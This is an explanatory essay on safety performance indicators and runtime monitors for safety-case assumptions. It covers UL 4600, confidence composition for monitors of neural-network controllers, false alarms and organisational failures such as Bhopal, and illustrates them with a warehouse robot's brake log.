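UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, builds monitoring into the safety case. It requires safety performance indicators, each of which attaches a measurement and a threshold to a claim. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, explain that a breach of the threshold means that the claim is false. If B stands for a breach and C for the claim, then

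B ⇒ ¬C

but the absence of a breach does not imply C. An indicator can refute a claim and can never prove one.

Lagging indicators count events that have already happened, such as collisions. Leading indicators, such as unexpected activations of an emergency stop, are meant to give warning before a serious loss. UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone. After a breach, the operator might lower the vehicles' speed, keep them out of certain areas or, in an extreme case, ground the whole fleet.

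A breach refutes the claim only if the threshold is right, and a company that sets a lenient threshold will see few breaches. This can happen under UL 4600 because, as *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out, the standard makes whoever writes the safety case responsible for defining what "safe" means.

Engineers can also store thresholds in a component's safety contract. Jaradat's doctoral thesis, *Contracts-based Maintenance of Safety Cases* (2018), compares these thresholds with operating data to detect mismatches between design assumptions and actual behaviour. It also uses contracts to trace which parts of a safety case a change affects, so that engineers do not have to repeat tests for the other parts. The thesis finds that contracts can help, but Jaradat describes this finding as preliminary. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road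 vehicleS* (2020) describes a project by DARPA, the US defence research agency, that aimed to replace evidence from development with values measured on the actual system as it runs.

### The robot's brake log

Suppose the warehouse robot records its braking rate on every stop. It must brake at 1.43 m/s² or more to stop within 2 m, as calculated earlier, and the owner sets a warning level somewhat higher.

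| Measured braking | Stopping distance | What it means | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² or more | Up to 1.6 m | The safety case's assumption is true | None |
| 1.6 to 2 m/s² | 1.6 to 1.85 m | The assumption is false, but the robot still stops in time | A technician looks for the cause at the next service |
| 1.43 to 1.6 m/s² | 1.85 to 2 m | Little margin is left | The maintenance manager inspects the brakes and floor the same day |
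| Below 1.43 m/s² | More than 2 m | The safety claim is false | The owner withdraws the claim and the supervisor stops the robot |

The log is well suited to detecting gradual brake wear. If braking weakens by 0.01 m/s² a week, the warning comes after 40 weeks, which leaves the manager 17 weeks to act before the claim becomes false.

There is no such warning with a wet floor, because braking drops to 1 m/s² at once. If the robot's first stop on the wet patch is at a shelf, the log shows the problem and the supervisor can close the aisle. If the first stop is for a person 2 m away, the robot hits them and the log only records why. The measurement is therefore a leading indicator of wear but may be a lagging indicator of water. A signal from the cleaning machine would warn of water earlier.

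The log could be misleading in two ways. A robot with perfect brakes may record only 0.8 m/s² when it stops gently at a shelf, so only stops at full braking should count. The threshold of 1.43 m/s² also assumes a reaction time of 0.3 s. If a software update raises that to 0.4 s, the robot needs about 1.67 m/s², and the claim becomes false before braking has fallen to the warning level. The owner should log both deceleration and reaction time and compare the resulting stopping distance with 2 m.

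### Hazards that nobody recorded

The robot can hit somebody who walks towards it even if its log shows braking of 2 m/s² on every stop. If a technician leaves a cover on the sensor, the robot doesn't brake for people at all, so there is nothing to log. Neither hazard has an indicator because neither is in the safety case. Adler and Klaes describe a similar problem with mobile robots in open work yards, where bicycles and many other objects move about. The robot's evasive manoeuvre may be wrong for a type of moving object that the engineers did not consider.

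Ratiu and colleagues partly address this problem by monitoring the indicators themselves. One of their "meta-indicators" detects when a high-level claim fails even though no indicator lower in the argument has registered a breach. This suggests that something is missing from the argument.

For the robot, the high-level measurement could be the distance to the nearest person when it stops. This should be 0.4 m if the person stands still. A person moving towards the robot at 0.2 m/s covers 0.26 m in the 1.3 s it takes to stop, leaving only 0.14 m. Because the brake log is normal but the distance is too short, the owner has to look for a cause other than the brakes and may, before anyone is hurt, discover the assumption that people stand still.

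This works only if near misses happen before a collision does and somebody measures them. A ceiling camera would measure them better than the robot's own sensor, which cannot record people it fails to detect. Ratiu and colleagues call their proposal initial work and have yet to validate the meta-indicators.

### Monitors for the assumptions behind a proof

Some systems need the result of a safety check within moments, for instance to switch to a backup controller. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) address this need for machines steered by a neural network in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*. Engineers can prove before use that such a machine is safe under certain assumptions, but repeating the proof during operation is usually too slow, so the researchers monitor the assumptions instead.

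In this method, engineers first prove safety under explicit assumptions and write down how these combine, for example that both A₁ and A₂ must be true. They then build a monitor for each assumption, which uses the machine's observations to estimate the probability that the assumption is true. Finally, they combine the estimates into one confidence value for the proof's guarantee.

Each monitor needs calibration. If it reports 0.8 on many occasions, the assumption should be true on about 80% of them. Overconfidence is the more dangerous error, so Ruchkin and colleagues measure it separately:

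max over p of [p − P(A | M = p)]

Here M is the monitor's output and p is a value it can take. The result is the largest amount by which the reported confidence exceeds the actual frequency. A monitor is conservative if this amount is zero or less.

When a proof needs both assumptions, one way to combine the monitors' outputs is to multiply them. If the robot's monitors output 0.9 for the brakes and 0.8 for the sensor, the product is 0.72. This is exact only if the two assumptions are independent, but if both estimates are right, the true probability that both assumptions hold is between 0.7 and 0.8 even if they are not. A weighted average can be much more misleading. With outputs of 0.1 and 1, the product is 0.1, but an equally weighted average is 0.55, even though one of the two necessary assumptions is probably false.

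The researchers tried both on two systems, a car that must climb a hill and an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. They compared the confidence values with whether each system remained safe. In the table, "error" is the average gap between confidence and actual frequency, and "separation" is a score on which 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Car: error | Car: separation | Underwater vehicle: error | Underwater vehicle: separation |
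|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 0.285 | 0.70 | 0.111 | 0.80 |
| Second monitor alone | 0.241 | 0.67 | 0.239 | 0.66 |
| Product | 0.129 | 0.78 | 0.107 | 0.82 |
| Weighted average | 0.223 | 0.74 | 0.188 | 0.81 |

The product was clearly better than either monitor alone for the car, but barely better than the first monitor for the underwater vehicle. A separation of about 0.8 means the method assigns more confidence to the safe case in a pair of one safe and one unsafe case about four times in five. That is useful as a warning but too weak to be the only protection.

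### False alarms

Ruchkin and colleagues also tried squaring the product, which lowers every confidence value between 0 and 1. This removed the overconfidence for the underwater vehicle but more than doubled the average error, from 0.107 to 0.239. It hardly reduced the overconfidence for the car. A more cautious monitor also tends to raise more false alarms.

The researchers count false alarms as safe. A robot that stops without reason hits nobody, but people who have to restart it every day may begin to ignore the alarm or ask somebody to switch it off. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 full stops a day, and measurement error alone puts one reading in 1,000 below 1.43 m/s². The supervisor then has to take the robot out of service about once a day even though nothing is wrong with it. If the rule requires two low readings in a row, and the errors are independent, this happens only about once in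 1,000 days. But on a wet floor, the robot then has to make a second bad stop before anyone acts.

Narrow assumptions also cause false alarms. Ruchkin and colleagues give the example of a proof that holds only if the sensors have no measurement noise. On a real machine, a monitor for that assumption would raise the alarm almost constantly. The robot's owner would have a milder version of this problem if the claim were withdrawn after every reading below 2 m/s², since a slightly damp floor would cause such a reading.

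Too many indicators can also overwhelm the people who read them. According to Leveson, NASA was collecting 600 measurements a month on the space shuttle programme just before the loss of Columbia, and none helped to predict it. One of Ratiu and colleagues' meta-indicators is meant to detect such overload by showing when an indicator is breached again before staff have finished analysing the previous breach.

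### Assumptions without a direct measurement

Some assumptions are hard to measure because the measuring instrument works only if they are true. For example, an infrared camera used to detect workers cannot count those whose jackets hide their body heat. To test the assumption that the camera can detect workers through their jackets, the owner could have somebody walk past it in the thickest jacket at the start of each shift. This test doesn't rely on the camera's records to show that a person was there.

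Other assumptions concern people and organisations. After the loss of Columbia, NASA set up an independent authority to approve exceptions to the shuttle's technical requirements. It could protect the crew only if engineers sought its approval, and no instrument measures whether they do. Leveson suggests monitoring how long approvals take, because engineers who wait too long may start to work around the process. A longer wait is only indirect evidence of this, so it should prompt a review of the cause.

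El Badaoui, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing a Novel Systems Thinking approach inspired by STPA*, separate assumptions that an indicator can track directly from those that need audits, training records or inspections. A training record is weaker evidence than a measurement because it shows that a driver attended a course, but not how they drive.

### Evidence from operation

El Badaoui and colleagues applied their approach to the United Kingdom's road network. They listed the organisations and people who influence road safety, drew the commands and feedback between them, and wrote down what each assumes about the others. They asked five questions about the commands and feedback: whether each is available, timely and accurate, who has authority over it, and within what limits it is valid.

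One assumption is that eCall, which sends data to the emergency services after a crash, is available whenever a qualifying collision occurs. The indicator is the share of such crashes in which the data arrived, and the operations manager of the emergency call centre monitors it. The listed responses include training operators and auditing recorded calls, but neither would repair a failed transmitter in the car. The call centre would also need crash reports from elsewhere to calculate the share, because it has no record of a crash if the car sends nothing.

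The study by El Badaoui and colleagues shows that a team can produce a plan for continuous monitoring of a very large system. It does not support their conclusion that such monitoring is essential for safe operation, because it reports no operating data, no detected breaches and no effect on deaths or injuries. The method calls for a threshold for every indicator, but the four worked examples give none. The researchers acknowledge two limitations: the large number of assumptions and the need for accurate, timely data.

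Leveson reports a trial at a drinking water treatment plant that comes closer to field evidence. Dokas and colleagues used an extension of STPA there and identified 43 warning signs, six of which the staff already used. Management and staff considered 14 of the signs important enough to add to the plant's safety system. Leveson does not report whether any of the signs later warned of an incident. She also says that documenting the assumptions behind TCAS took her a reasonable amount of effort, but she calls this experience anecdotal.

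### Organisations that see a breach and carry on

In 1984, a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, released methyl isocyanate, a toxic gas, in one of the worst industrial accidents in history. The plant was supposed to keep the chemical cool, but somebody had turned off the refrigeration unit, probably to save money. According to Leveson, the staff then raised the threshold of the high-temperature alarm, so it could no longer give an early warning. An audit two years earlier had found many of the plant's safety devices broken or inadequate, and the company did not make sure they were repaired.

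In other cases nobody checks the assumptions. Two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, after the pilots had received conflicting instructions from TCAS and from air traffic control. Safety depended on two controllers being on duty and on airlines training their pilots to follow TCAS in such a conflict. Leveson writes that the control centre had not met the first condition at night for some time, and that the airline's training had long failed to meet the second. Someone could have checked both conditions from a duty roster and a training plan, but apparently either nobody was responsible for checking the training or whoever was responsible was not doing it.

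Agreeing in advance how to respond to a breach makes it harder to carry on after one. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts does this by making stopping the default. The warehouse's owner could authorize the supervisor to stop a robot without asking the manager responsible for deliveries. The owner should also protect the thresholds. If a manager wants to lower the 1.43 m/s² limit during a busy week, whoever approved the safety case should have to approve the change, with a new calculation to support it.
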